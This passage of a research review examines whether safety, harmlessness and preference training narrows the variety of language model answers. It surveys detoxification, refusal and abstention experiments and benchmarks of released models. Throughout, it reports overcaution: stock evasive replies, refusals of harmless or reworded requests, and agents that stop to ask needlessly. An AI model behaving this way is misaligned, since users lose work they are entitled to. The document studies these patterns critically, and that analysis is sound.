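The Think model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and this format might push all its answers towards the same conclusion. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by inserting an empty block of reasoning, which made the model answer immediately. On the mathematics tasks, variety stayed about as low as before, while accuracy fell by 18 to 32 points. They conclude that removing the reasoning never restores variety and that the loss is in the model's weights.

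Their own measurements contradict this for summarisation. Without reasoning, the embedding distance between summaries of Reddit posts rose from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35, and it roughly doubled on both news datasets. But the summaries became much worse. On one news dataset, the share that a judge model preferred to a reference summary fell from 98% to 50%, so some of the added variety probably came from bad summaries. The weights can still produce more varied text than the model normally does, but the good text may not be more varied.

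### Lost errors and lost answers

Karouzos and colleagues repeated the measurement on only the correct answers for six tasks whose answers can be checked automatically. The last column below divides the fall in diversity among correct answers by the fall among all answers, as a rough guide to how much of the loss is genuine narrowing.

| Task | All answers, base | All answers, Instruct | Correct answers, base | Correct answers, Instruct | Share that is narrowing |
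|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, instructions with checkable rules | 0.349 | 0.154 | 0.333 | 0.155 | 91% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 | 0.057 | 0.119 | 0.057 | 70% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 | 0.078 | 0.135 | 0.074 | 65% |
| MBPP, simple programs | 0.291 | 0.069 | 0.196 | 0.058 | 62% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 | 0.101 | 0.145 | 0.087 | 60% |
| HumanEval | 0.411 | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.091 | 10% |

In their text, Karouzos and colleagues give somewhat lower shares for narrowing: 83% for IFEval, 57% to 64% for mathematics and under 10% for HumanEval. They give 38% for MBPP, but their measurements imply about 62%, so they may have swapped the shares for narrowing and removed errors. The structure of correct programs also points to real narrowing on MBPP, because the average difference between them fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think.

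The HumanEval figure is the least reliable. The distance between correct answers can be measured only on problems that a model solves at least twice. The base model solved only 14% of the 164 problems at least once in 16 attempts, so its score covers at most 23 problems. Those were probably easy ones, where correct programs look alike whichever model writes them. Instruct solved 98% of the problems, so its score covers harder ones too. If harder problems allow more varied solutions, the comparison understates the narrowing. The same bias could affect the other tasks, though less severely.

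The base model also had little variety to lose on some tasks. Its correct answers to a GSM8K problem amounted to 1.7 effective answers, compared with 1.3 for the final Think model. That difference can still matter when a developer takes the majority answer from many attempts. Karouzos and colleagues compared two models that each got about 49% of MATH-Algebra problems right. A majority vote over 16 attempts raised accuracy by 15 points for the model whose correct answers were twice as varied, and by 7 points for the other.

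### Models that are too varied

Comparing an assistant with its base model assumes that the base model has the right amount of variety. Skobelev and colleagues instead compare models with people. They use the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same question match:

C(p) = Σ pᵢ².

The collision ratio R is the model's collision probability divided by the people's. The model is too uniform if R is above 1 and too varied if R is below 1.

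Suppose 50% of doctors would lead with physiotherapy for chronic pain, 30% with non-opioid drugs and 20% with a careful account of opioids. Two doctors picked at random would agree 38% of the time. If a model splits its answers 80%, 15% and 5% among the same options, two of its answers match 66.5% of the time, so R is 1.75. A model that chooses evenly among the three has an R of 0.88 and leads with the account of opioids more often than doctors do.

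In tests on three large opinion surveys, three of four instruction-tuned models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models wrote more varied programs than people did. Skobelev and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the human answers. With enough data, the survey ratios came close to 1 for all four models, and the programming ratios moved towards 1 from above and below.

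They explain this by splitting the expected ratio into parts. For a single next token,

E[R] = 1 + [V + Σ bᵢ² + 2 Σ pᵢbᵢ] / C(p),

where V is the variance between repeated training runs and bᵢ is the average error in the model's probability for option i. The first two terms in the brackets can only make the model more uniform. The last is negative if the model gives too little probability to common answers, and it can outweigh the others. In the even three-way split, V is zero, the squared errors add 0.047 and the last term subtracts 0.093, which gives the ratio of 0.88. Fine-tuning on limited data can therefore leave a model too uniform or too varied.

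Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the two collision probabilities can't differ by more than √KL(p‖q), where p is the human distribution and q the model's. This bound is useful for survey questions with a few possible replies, but of little use for long answers. A divergence of 0.01 per token adds up to 2 over 200 tokens. The bound is then about 1.4, but two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

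These results fit the Olmo measurements. Fine-tuning teaches a model roughly as much variety as its examples contain, if there are enough of them. A model fine-tuned on examples from a large population becomes about as varied as that population. But if every answer about pain in the data says to see a doctor, a model that learns the data well will rarely answer questions about pain any other way.

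### Answers a model cannot give on request

A model that always recommends physiotherapy might still give a good account of opioids when asked. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, call this ability steerability and distinguish its loss from a narrow default. They used questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six pairs of values, they trained one copy of a model towards each value.

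They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini and versions of Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 in this way, and also tried DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama-3.1. With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data, even on questions about work and family, which the training had left out. As training went on, the models also became worse at taking the other side when the prompt described it and told them to follow it. In DPO and RLHF, a weaker KL penalty made this decline worse. The models kept the ability longer in free text, where some could still argue for a view they no longer picked from a list.

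Dierking and colleagues then asked the models which of two answers expressed a given view. On most questions where steering failed, the models could no longer tell. Refusal to follow the instruction explained only a small share of the failures. A little extra training on this recognition task raised both recognition and steerability in Llama-3.1 from near zero to over 90%, while the model mostly kept its trained default. The recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, which may account for part of the recovery. But a few updates could not have taught the model these values from scratch, so the earlier training had probably made the knowledge hard to use without erasing it.

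The questions follow the psychologist Geert Hofstede's description of cultures. One of the six pairs concerns uncertainty avoidance, a preference for rules and predictability over ambiguity that resembles caution. Defaults collapsed for both sides of all six pairs, so training a model to welcome uncertainty narrowed it as well. This suggests that one-sided training is enough to narrow a model, even when it doesn't favour caution. But these were choices between two acceptable answers, and safety training that rejects only harmful answers need not be one-sided in this way.

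### Separating the safety examples

These experiments compare stages, datasets or opposing values. None of them varies caution while holding the rest of training fixed, and every Olmo stage that includes safety examples also trains the model on many other things.

The Olmo 3 data would allow a more direct test because they list safety sets separately. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the same recipe, reports that two safety sets, CoCoNot and WildJailbreak, supply roughly 3% of the fine-tuning examples (60,922 of about 2.1 million) and 10% of the DPO pairs (14,634 of about 150,000). For *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a study of multilingual safety training, researchers prepared a general dataset to go with their own safety examples. They started from the Instruct fine-tuning data and removed everything from a third set, WildGuardMix, along with every reply that opened with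 a refusal.

To test for narrowing, researchers could train one copy of the base model on the full data and another on the same data with the safety examples replaced by an equal number of ordinary ones, then compare the variety of acceptable answers each gives to harmless prompts. Removing the safety examples only from Instruct fine-tuning would not be enough, because Instruct starts from a Think model that has already been through its own post-training. Deleting refusals would also leave some caution in the data. Other models wrote many of the ordinary answers, and a filter that looks only for refusals would keep an answer about back pain that lists three exercises and then recommends a doctor.

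## Experiments on harm penalties, refusal and abstention

Some experiments directly train a model to write less toxic text, refuse harmful requests or abstain when unsure. Most of them show which acceptable outputs the model stops producing, but they don't measure how much less varied its answers become, because few sample several answers to the same harmless prompt.

### Toxicity filters and minority dialects

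*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) applied four detoxification methods to GPT-2 medium. One fine-tuned the model on non-toxic comments. The other three steered or filtered its text with a toxicity classifier or a second language model, without changing its weights.

They then measured perplexity on non-toxic tweets. One steering method, PPLM, raised it by a factor of 2.1 on tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 on tweets that mentioned minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Unmodified GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African-American English as on their equivalents in White-aligned English. As the researchers strengthened another steering method, GeDi, that ratio rose to almost 400.

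Crowdworkers also found that all four methods made continuations less toxic but caused them to stray from the topic, and they strayed more when the prompt was in African-American English.

Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Annotators who don't know African-American English often misjudge it as toxic, and many toxic comments target minorities, so a classifier learns to treat the dialect and identity words as signs of toxicity. The classifier then works like the cautious scorer in the pain example, so stronger detoxification does more damage.

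Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, filtered the training data instead. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a large collection of web pages, and three more on versions without the documents that a classifier scored above a given toxicity level. The table shows how many documents each filter kept, and the share of prompts for which the same classifier rated at least one of 25 continuations toxic.

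| Highest toxicity score allowed | Documents kept | Toxic output, non-toxic prompts | Toxic output, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |

The first filter removed 15% of the documents and lowered the toxic share on non-toxic prompts by 16 percentage points. The last step removed another 35% of the documents and lowered that share by 3 points, though the reduction was larger on toxic prompts.

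The strictest filter also made the model about as bad at predicting text as an unfiltered model a third of its size. The average token became about 59% less likely in the most toxic documents, where this is intended, and about 16% less likely in the least toxic ones. The unfiltered model had predicted text about actresses and actors equally well, but filtering worsened prediction more for text about actresses. Among ethnic groups, prediction worsened most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best.

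After strong detoxification, most continuations that the classifier still rated as very likely toxic were false positives, according to human raters. Under the strictest filter, 30% of the continuations with a score above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Filtering harder on the same score might therefore remove additional acceptable text but very little toxic text.

Narrowing can also leave prediction loss almost unchanged. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter on a model's outputs lets through at least a fraction ε of every kind of text, it can't raise the loss on a text of n tokens by more than −ln(ε)/n per token. If a filter blocks 99% of texts about actresses, for example, those texts become up to 100 times rarer, but the loss on a 100-token text rises by at most 0.046 per token, which would look negligible next to the differences above. A small rise in loss therefore doesn't rule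 out damage, though a large one is good evidence of it.

A model's outputs can become less diverse without becoming much safer. In *UniDetox* (2025), which compares detoxification methods on several models, placing a safety instruction before the prompt significantly reduced the diversity of the generated text, but it made OPT-6.7B only slightly less toxic and failed to detoxify Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B effectively.

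### Stock replies in early harmlessness training

Training against harm can produce a stock reply, as it did in Anthropic's first assistants. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained models of up to 52 billion parameters on two sets of comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Many of the early models gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question. They recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

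Bai and colleagues concluded that they had optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A reply such as "I can't answer that" is easy to learn and probably earns a very good harmlessness score. Their data collection made the problem worse, because the crowdworkers were trying to provoke harmful replies and picked the *more* harmful of two at each turn. The comparisons therefore included many examples of what to avoid, but few of thoughtful replies to difficult requests. Using a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

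The models' lack of variety also complicated later training. Bai and colleagues wanted to collect new comparisons from their latest models, but reinforcement learning tends to lower the entropy of a model's outputs, which would have made the new data less diverse. They deployed several versions of the model at once to compensate.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) describes another cause of evasive answers. Anthropic had asked crowdworkers simply to choose the less harmful reply, and they had often rewarded evasion, so part of the apparent downside of safety came from the instructions they were given. For new tests, Anthropic told crowdworkers to prefer the more thoughtful of two equally harmless replies. By this standard, the older kind of assistant became worse at harmlessness late in training, probably because it kept becoming more evasive.

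In the new method, a model criticised and rewrote its own harmful replies using 16 written principles, and a model also judged which of two replies was less harmful. The resulting assistant was almost never evasive, but when the researchers trained it for too long, it answered most provocative prompts with new stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

Several changes seemed to make the replies better and more diverse, judging by samples. One was to limit the judging model's confidence. When it reasoned step by step, it usually put the probability that one reply was better close to 0% or 100%, so the researchers moved these values to between 40% and 60%. By the usual formula for fitting a reward model, a 99% preference implies a reward gap of 4.6, while a 60% preference implies a gap of 0.4, so training reduces the probability of the lower-scoring reply far less.

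### Over-refusal as a classification error

A model that refuses some requests and answers others is acting as a classifier, whether or not it contains a separate one. Suppose that answering a harmless request earns u points, answering a harmful one costs h points, and refusing scores zero. If the chance that a request is harmful is q, answering is worth (1 − q)u − qh on average, so the best policy is to refuse whenever

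q > u / (u + h).

With u at 1 and h at 9, the model should refuse any request with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. Raising h to 99 lowers the threshold to 1%. The heavier penalty doesn't make the model any better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

In an invented example, a model gives a danger score to each of 10,000 requests, 100 of which are harmful. The scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for harmless requests and on 3 for harmful ones. The last row of the table shows a model that separates the two groups better, with the harmful scores centred on 4.

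| Model | Refuses above | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 84 of 100 | 225 of 9,900 |
| Original, more cautious | 1 | 98 of 100 | 1,571 of 9,900 |
| Better at telling them apart | 2 | 98 of 100 | 225 of 9,900 |

Lowering the threshold catches 14 more harmful requests but turns away 1,346 more harmless ones, almost 100 for each additional harmful request caught. The better model catches just as many harmful requests without turning away any additional harmless ones. More caution and better discrimination therefore get the same score in a test that contains only harmful requests.

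Tests of over-refusal therefore include harmless requests. *XSTest* (2023) found substantial over-refusal in several leading models of the time and attributed it to oversensitivity to certain words and phrases. One version of Llama 2 explained how to blow up a balloon, while another called the question meaningless. *OR-Bench* (2024), which contains 80,000 prompts, also counts refusals of borderline requests that have a safe answer, such as a shopkeeper's question about which shoplifting methods to look out for. Across 32 models, it found that safer models also tended to refuse more harmless requests, as *RefusalBench* (2026) notes. Differences in refusal threshold alone would produce such a correlation. Methods that judge the safety of the answer rather than the request, as in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), aim to reduce this trade-off.

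### Refusals by current systems

Over-refusal remained common in specialised work in 2026. Weidener and colleagues, at a company that applies AI to science, wrote 47 protein-design tasks in three versions each. The versions differ only in the target, which is an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, or one from a tightly regulated organism or toxin. They gave all 141 prompts to 19 models, five times each, and refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

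That range includes refusals of the riskiest versions, so it doesn't measure over-refusal. Even for those versions, the right response is debatable, since a protein that binds a bacterial toxin might be a treatment. Weidener and colleagues measure how well a model distinguishes risky prompts from safe ones using Youden's J, the share of risky prompts it refuses minus the share of safe prompts it refuses. Grok 4.20 had the highest J, 0.79, but ranked only seventh by overall refusals. The J of Claude Opus 4.7 was 65% lower than that of earlier versions, and the model was no better at detecting the riskiest prompts, which suggests that it had mainly become more likely to refuse safe ones.

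J is also flawed because it weights the two rates equally, even though harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones in ordinary use. In the invented example, J is 0.82 at both thresholds, although the lower one leads to seven times as many refusals of harmless requests.

Almost all (99.8%) of the refusals by Anthropic's models carried the same policy code. Changing these models' general instructions moved their refusal rates by at most 6.7 percentage points, compared with 27 to 87 points for the other models in that test. Weidener and colleagues conclude that the refusals come from the service through which people access the models rather than from the models' weights.

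Refusals of this kind also occurred in two later benchmarks. *GlobeBench* (2026) tests how well 20 language models can simulate interactive environments in text. Four Claude models accounted for all 3,696 refusals by providers, and nearly all the refusals cited restrictions on cyber content. The table gives each model's score on the items it answered and its overall score with refusals counted as failures.

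| Model | Items refused | Score on answered items | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 80% | 37% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 44% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41% | 37% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41% | 45% | 26% |

The newer version in each line refused far less than the older one and did about as well on the items it answered. Some of the refused items may have involved risky material, so these refusal rates are also only an upper limit on over-refusal.

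The refusals in *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) are harder to defend. Models had to choose between a sure option and a gamble. In one version of the task, Claude Opus 5.5 refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did. Swapping two options doesn't change how dangerous a question is, so these refusals were triggered by wording. Here too, a safety filter issued the refusals and gave no reasons. Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 never refused.

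A filter outside the model can block a good answer without making the model any less likely to write it. The refusal rates of released systems therefore measure what users lose, but not how safety training changed the spread of the model's own answers.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Penalising false statements works in much the same way. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one −k, and "I don't know" scores 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, guessing is worth p − k(1 − p), so it should answer only when

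p > k / (1 + k).

Without a penalty for wrong answers, a guess can never lower the score, so training on that score gives a model no incentive to abstain.

The next table applies the rule to an invented model whose confidence is accurate and spread evenly between 0% and 100%.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | Right | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 50% | 50% | 0% |
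| 1 | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 21.9% | 3.1% | 75% |
| 9 | 90% | 9.5% | 0.5% | 90% |

The first penalty prevents three errors for every right answer lost. Raising the penalty from 3 to 9 loses almost five right answers for each additional error prevented. As with refusals, better discrimination between right and wrong answers would help more than a heavier penalty. A model that could identify exactly which half of its answers were right could abstain on the other half and lose no right answers.

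Abstention narrows a model's outputs only when the model withholds an answer that would have been right, and the right answers it withholds tend to be the ones it is least sure of. They are especially likely to be lost on questions where experts disagree. If a grader marks a careful account of long-term opioid use as false whenever it contradicts one guideline, a truthfulness penalty will push the model towards recommending physiotherapy or saying "ask your doctor", just as a harm penalty would.

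Abstaining gives a model fewer chances to make errors, so an error rate is hard to interpret without the abstention rate. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) studies how often coding models recommend software packages that don't exist. In tests from April 2026, GPT-5.4-mini refused 31.5% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 18.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 8.1%, DeepSeek V3.2 2.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 1.3%. These gaps don't show the effect of penalizing wrong answers, because the models differ in many other ways and a refusal may not reflect doubt about the answer.

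### Agents that stop to ask

An agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, can do the equivalent of abstaining by stopping to ask. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, studied this behaviour in four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The agents worked on 144 tasks with simulated tools, with half the tasks used for training and half for testing. Other language models scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness. Plaut trained the agents with DPO to raise the safety score, the helpfulness score, or both.

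In one task, a user asks for a larger dose of the diabetes drug metformin without saying how much. Before safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and entered it in the patient's record, which scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After training, it asked what the new dose should be, which scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

Across all the training runs, the safer an agent became, the less helpful it was (R² = 0.77 for a linear fit). Some of this isn't a real loss, because Plaut removed safety from the definition of helpfulness, so an agent that guesses a dose counts as fully helpful. But the scoring doesn't force a trade-off, since an agent can often do well on both by looking up the missing information before it acts. Among the stored attempts used for training, the two scores were almost uncorrelated (R² = 0.01), and one judge gave GPT-5.1 an average of at least 2.5 on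 both.

None of the trained agents learned to do this reliably. Training on the average of the two scores only produced another point on the same line, though Plaut warns that this version used many fewer pairs. Plaut does not establish the mechanism. The pairs came largely from other models' attempts, so the squeezing effect may have strengthened whatever safe behaviour was already most likely, such as stopping to ask.

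Caution also proved hard to undo. On average, 84% of the gain in safety remained after later training for helpfulness, while little or none of the gain in helpfulness remained after later training for safety. Plaut can't rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective. If the result holds more widely, developers couldn't count on later helpfulness training to restore what safety training removed.

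### The "safety tax" on reasoning

Safety training can also damage skills unrelated to harm. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a model trained to reason step by step, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. They tried two datasets. In DirectRefusal, every response is the same short piece of reasoning and a refusal. In SafeChain, the model reasons at length before it responds. The table gives average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that the model answered harmfully.

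| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the model's accuracy by more than the reasoning training had raised it. SafeChain lowered accuracy by 7 points and left many harmful answers. Huang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seems unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training.

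DirectRefusal teaches a model to think briefly as well as to refuse, and the brief thinking alone could ruin its performance in mathematics. Training on 1,000 harmless questions with equally short reasoning would show how much of the loss comes from the format. Results from two other models add to the doubt that refusal caused the loss. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, SafeChain lowered the accuracy of LIMO-32B by 8 points without making it any safer. A model from DeepSeek lost only 1 point, while its harmful answers fell from 51% to 42%. DeepSeek's own reasoning model had written the SafeChain responses, and Huang and colleagues suspect that examples close to a model's usual style do less damage.

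Accuracy alone also can't show whether the model lost good solutions or only gave them less often, which pass@k could.

### Diversity and safety in the same models

Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, measured safety, false refusals and diversity together. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to follow instructions, then trained it further on a mixture of general and safety preference data. They compared PPO, DPO and two methods related to DPO, called KTO and ORPO.

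Diversity is the average embedding distance among 16 answers to the same prompt, averaged over four sets of harmless prompts. The next two columns give the share of harmful prompts that received a harmful answer in two datasets the models weren't trained on. The last column gives false refusals on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions. All results are at a temperature of 1.

| Training | Diversity | Harmful answers, BeaverTails | Harmful answers, DataAdvisor | False refusals |
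|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.282 | 58% | 91% | 1.4% |
| PPO | 0.279 | 18% | 2% | 5.2% |
| DPO | 0.264 | 11% | 2% | 2.2% |
| KTO | 0.240 | 29% | 34% | 0.9% |
| ORPO | 0.289 | 42% | 46% | 1.7% |

PPO and DPO removed most of the harmful answers while reducing diversity on harmless prompts by only 1% and 6%, respectively. KTO reduced diversity by 15% and was less safe than either. The safest models did not lose the most diversity, as would be expected if narrowing were simply a result of making models safer. Janiak and colleagues write that every method except ORPO reduced diversity, but by their figures PPO raised it slightly on two of the four sets.

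These differences are small for a measure with known flaws, and confidence intervals based on resampling the prompts don't cover chance differences between training runs. On prompts like those in the training data, all four methods kept harmful answers below 9%, and clear differences in safety appeared only on unfamiliar prompts. The safety ranking also depends on the model. In a repeat of the experiment with Qwen2, KTO gave harmful answers to about 16% of the unfamiliar harmful prompts and DPO to 42%, the reverse of their order in LLaMA-7B.

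Ordinary instructions rarely resemble dangerous requests, so the low rates of false refusal are less reassuring than they look. The researchers also had to prevent over-refusal when they set up PPO, so they chose the KL penalty to keep the model's divergence from its starting point below 6. False refusals rose steeply beyond that. With a weaker penalty, the same data and reward model would have produced a much more evasive assistant.

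Janiak and colleagues' design doesn't quite isolate the effect of adding safety preferences, although they say it does. The model without safety data also lacks the general preference data, which can change diversity by itself. A fifth model, trained on the general preferences alone, would have separated the two effects. None of these experiments, from toxicity filters to agents, adds or removes only the safety data and then measures the variety of acceptable answers to harmless prompts.

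## Observations of released models and of people who use them

Most people use only released models, so comparisons of these models come closest to what they experience. Researchers can put the same open-ended question to dozens of models, or compare a model's answers with people's. But they can't control how developers trained the models, so risk-averse training is only one of many possible explanations for what they find.

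### One metaphor for time

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real requests that have many reasonable answers, such as requests for ideas. They sampled 50 answers per prompt from each of 25 models and measured the similarity of the answers' embeddings, with identical texts scoring 1. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. The 50 most similar answers to a prompt came from about eight models on average. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly called it a river, while a smaller cluster of answers called it a weaver.

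These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar good answers ought to be. The original study compared them with scores for pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which are typically about 0.11. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two sensible answers to the same prompt would score higher than that. They reanalysed answers from 43 of the original models and picked out pairs that answered the same prompt with different ideas. Those pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of all same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety.

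Models therefore repeat ideas, but the excess is two- to threefold, far smaller than the original comparison suggests. Even that excess doesn't establish narrowing, because the new baseline leaves out every pair that shares an idea, and people answering the same prompt would also produce some such pairs.

Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each answer compared time to. In the original data, 90% mentioned a river and only 3% mentioned weaving. In their own sample of 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, 80% of answers mentioned a river. The answers were more concentrated on a single idea than the description of two clusters implies. However, answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. A matching set of human answers would show whether models overuse the metaphor.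 The researchers tried to collect one in a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

Both teams also used top-p sampling, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. This removes some rare answers regardless of how a model was trained.

*Artificial Hivemind* also provides more direct evidence on the theory of narrowing. Twenty-five people rated each of 750 answers. Reward models' scores agreed less well with the average human rating when Jiang and colleagues looked only at answers that people had rated about equally. They conclude that reward models give different scores to equally good answers, which could lead training to favour one of them. With a small KL penalty, even slight differences in score would have a large effect. But a correlation tends to fall when the data cover a narrower range,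 because there is less real variation to predict. A more direct test would measure how much the scores of equally rated answers differ and compare this with the β used in training.

### Base models against finished ones

*Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025) compares Llama 3.1 with four assistants built from it, at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Three come from successive stages of the Tülu 3 recipe (supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning), and the fourth is Meta's Instruct version.

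Each model was first asked 1,500 times for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The assistants strongly preferred 7, and their answers deviated from an even spread at least roughly ten times as much as the base model's. The base model also chose 7 most often, though by a much smaller margin, so post-training seems to have amplified an existing preference. When the models wrote ten random numbers in a row, the assistants usually repeated none, while the base model's sequences most often contained three repeats, as truly random sequences do.

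The models then played 500 ten-round games of rock paper scissors, and a hiding game with seven places to hide. Their opponent could see the probability of each move and always countered the most likely one. A model's loss rate therefore approximates the average probability of its most likely move. The table gives the percentage of rounds each model lost.

| Model | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hiding, 8B | Hiding, 70B |
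|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 33 | 33 | 14 | 14 |
| Base | 48 | 49 | 33 | 25 |
| Tülu, fine-tuning only | 51 | 48 | 59 | 47 |
| Tülu, with DPO | 58 | 55 | 75 | 65 |
| Tülu, all stages | 61 | 56 | 78 | 67 |
| Llama Instruct | 58 | 67 | 57 | 69 |

Fine-tuning alone made little difference in rock paper scissors but a large difference in the hiding game. DPO made the models more predictable in both. None of the moves is dangerous, false or embarrassing, so a penalty on bad outputs could have caused these changes only indirectly.

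In a smaller test, people compared four-line poems by the 70B base model and two of the assistants. On each of the four topics, the base model wrote the poem judged most original. It never wrote the most pleasant poem, and it wrote the best-liked one on only one topic. Preference had a rank correlation of 0.34 with pleasantness and −0.08 with originality. Each model wrote only five poems per topic, so the individual results are uncertain, but they suggest that training on ordinary preferences could make poems less original.

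### Variety between individuals

A model can give varied answers without reproducing the way people differ. When a group of patients choose different treatments, each patient might have a settled preference, or each might be unsure and choose differently every time. Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, used two psychological experiments that distinguish these possibilities.

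Murthy and colleagues compared language models with people who had picked a colour for each of 199 words, twice. They measured variety as how much more the colours differed between participants than between one participant's two choices. People averaged 15.8. The researchers simulated 150 participants with each of ten 7-billion-parameter models, by changing the temperature or adding different text before the question. Every model that gave usable answers scored below the human average.

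They also compared versions of the models with and without preference training. Preference training lowered the measure by about 0.5 in their regression. If that figure is on the same scale as the human average, most of the models' shortfall must have come from something else. The Gemma models were an exception, since preference training did not reduce their variety when the researchers changed the temperature. For the word "skin", some models even gave a wider range of tones than the US-based participants.

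In the second experiment, people and models judged which of two things is more similar to a third, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. A clustering method used the answers to estimate the probability that a group holds more than one concept of a word. For people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Most models scored lower, and preference training reduced the probability by a further 0.08 on average. Unlike people, the models generally did not show more variety for politicians than for animals. Murthy and colleagues speculate that developers may pay more attention to political subjects in alignment training, but their comparison cannot test this.

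It also provides little evidence about human raters. Only one of the five pairs involved preference training on human feedback, and the version without that training, the Llama 2 base model, gave too many unusable answers in both experiments. In every pair that could be compared in full, the feedback came from other language models.

### Factual claims over three years

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, found that the variety of factual claims in models' answers rose over time. It should have fallen if each generation of models were more cautious and therefore narrower. They tested 27 assistants released between late 2022 and August 2025 on 155 topics, from free speech to the Falklands War. They put 200 differently worded requests about each topic to every model, both with and without web pages to draw on. Another model split the 1.7 million answers into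 70 million claims, and software grouped together claims that implied each other.

The researchers measured variety as the effective number of different claims. Samples of equal size would miss more of a varied model's rare claims, so they reduced the samples until each covered about the same share of what its model would produce. Variety rose from one version to the next in the Llama, Gemma and OpenAI families, with the largest gains in Gemma 3 and GPT-5, but not in Qwen.

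Even so, every model's claims were less varied than those in the top 40 pages of a Google search. Search scored 3,110 and GPT-5, the best model, scored 2,621. Search's score was therefore 18.7% higher than GPT-5's, which means GPT-5 was 15.7% below search. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) mistakenly puts GPT-5 at least 18.7% below search. The average model scored about 940 when it answered from memory and about 1,600 when it could draw on web pages.

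Larger models were less varied than smaller ones. Small models scored about 220 more than medium-sized ones, which averaged about 910 without web pages, and large models scored about 190 less. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorise more and so repeat the same well-known facts. Small models may also make more mistakes, which could raise their scores because false claims count as much as true ones.

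The rise over time is good evidence against steady narrowing, but it concerns a different kind of variety from what most experiments measure. The answer counts imply one answer per request in each setting, so the score shows how much a model's claims vary as the wording changes. A model that always gave the same answer to a repeated request could still score highly. Longer and more detailed answers may also have contributed to the rise. When the researchers measured embedding similarity instead, most of the improvement disappeared, although GPT-5 still stood out.

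The study included no base models, so it can't show how much variety post-training removed from each generation. The gains could have come from less damaging post-training, or from base models that improved enough to offset the damage. The gains do show that any caution developers added between 2022 and 2025 did not outweigh their other changes.

### A preference for existing policies

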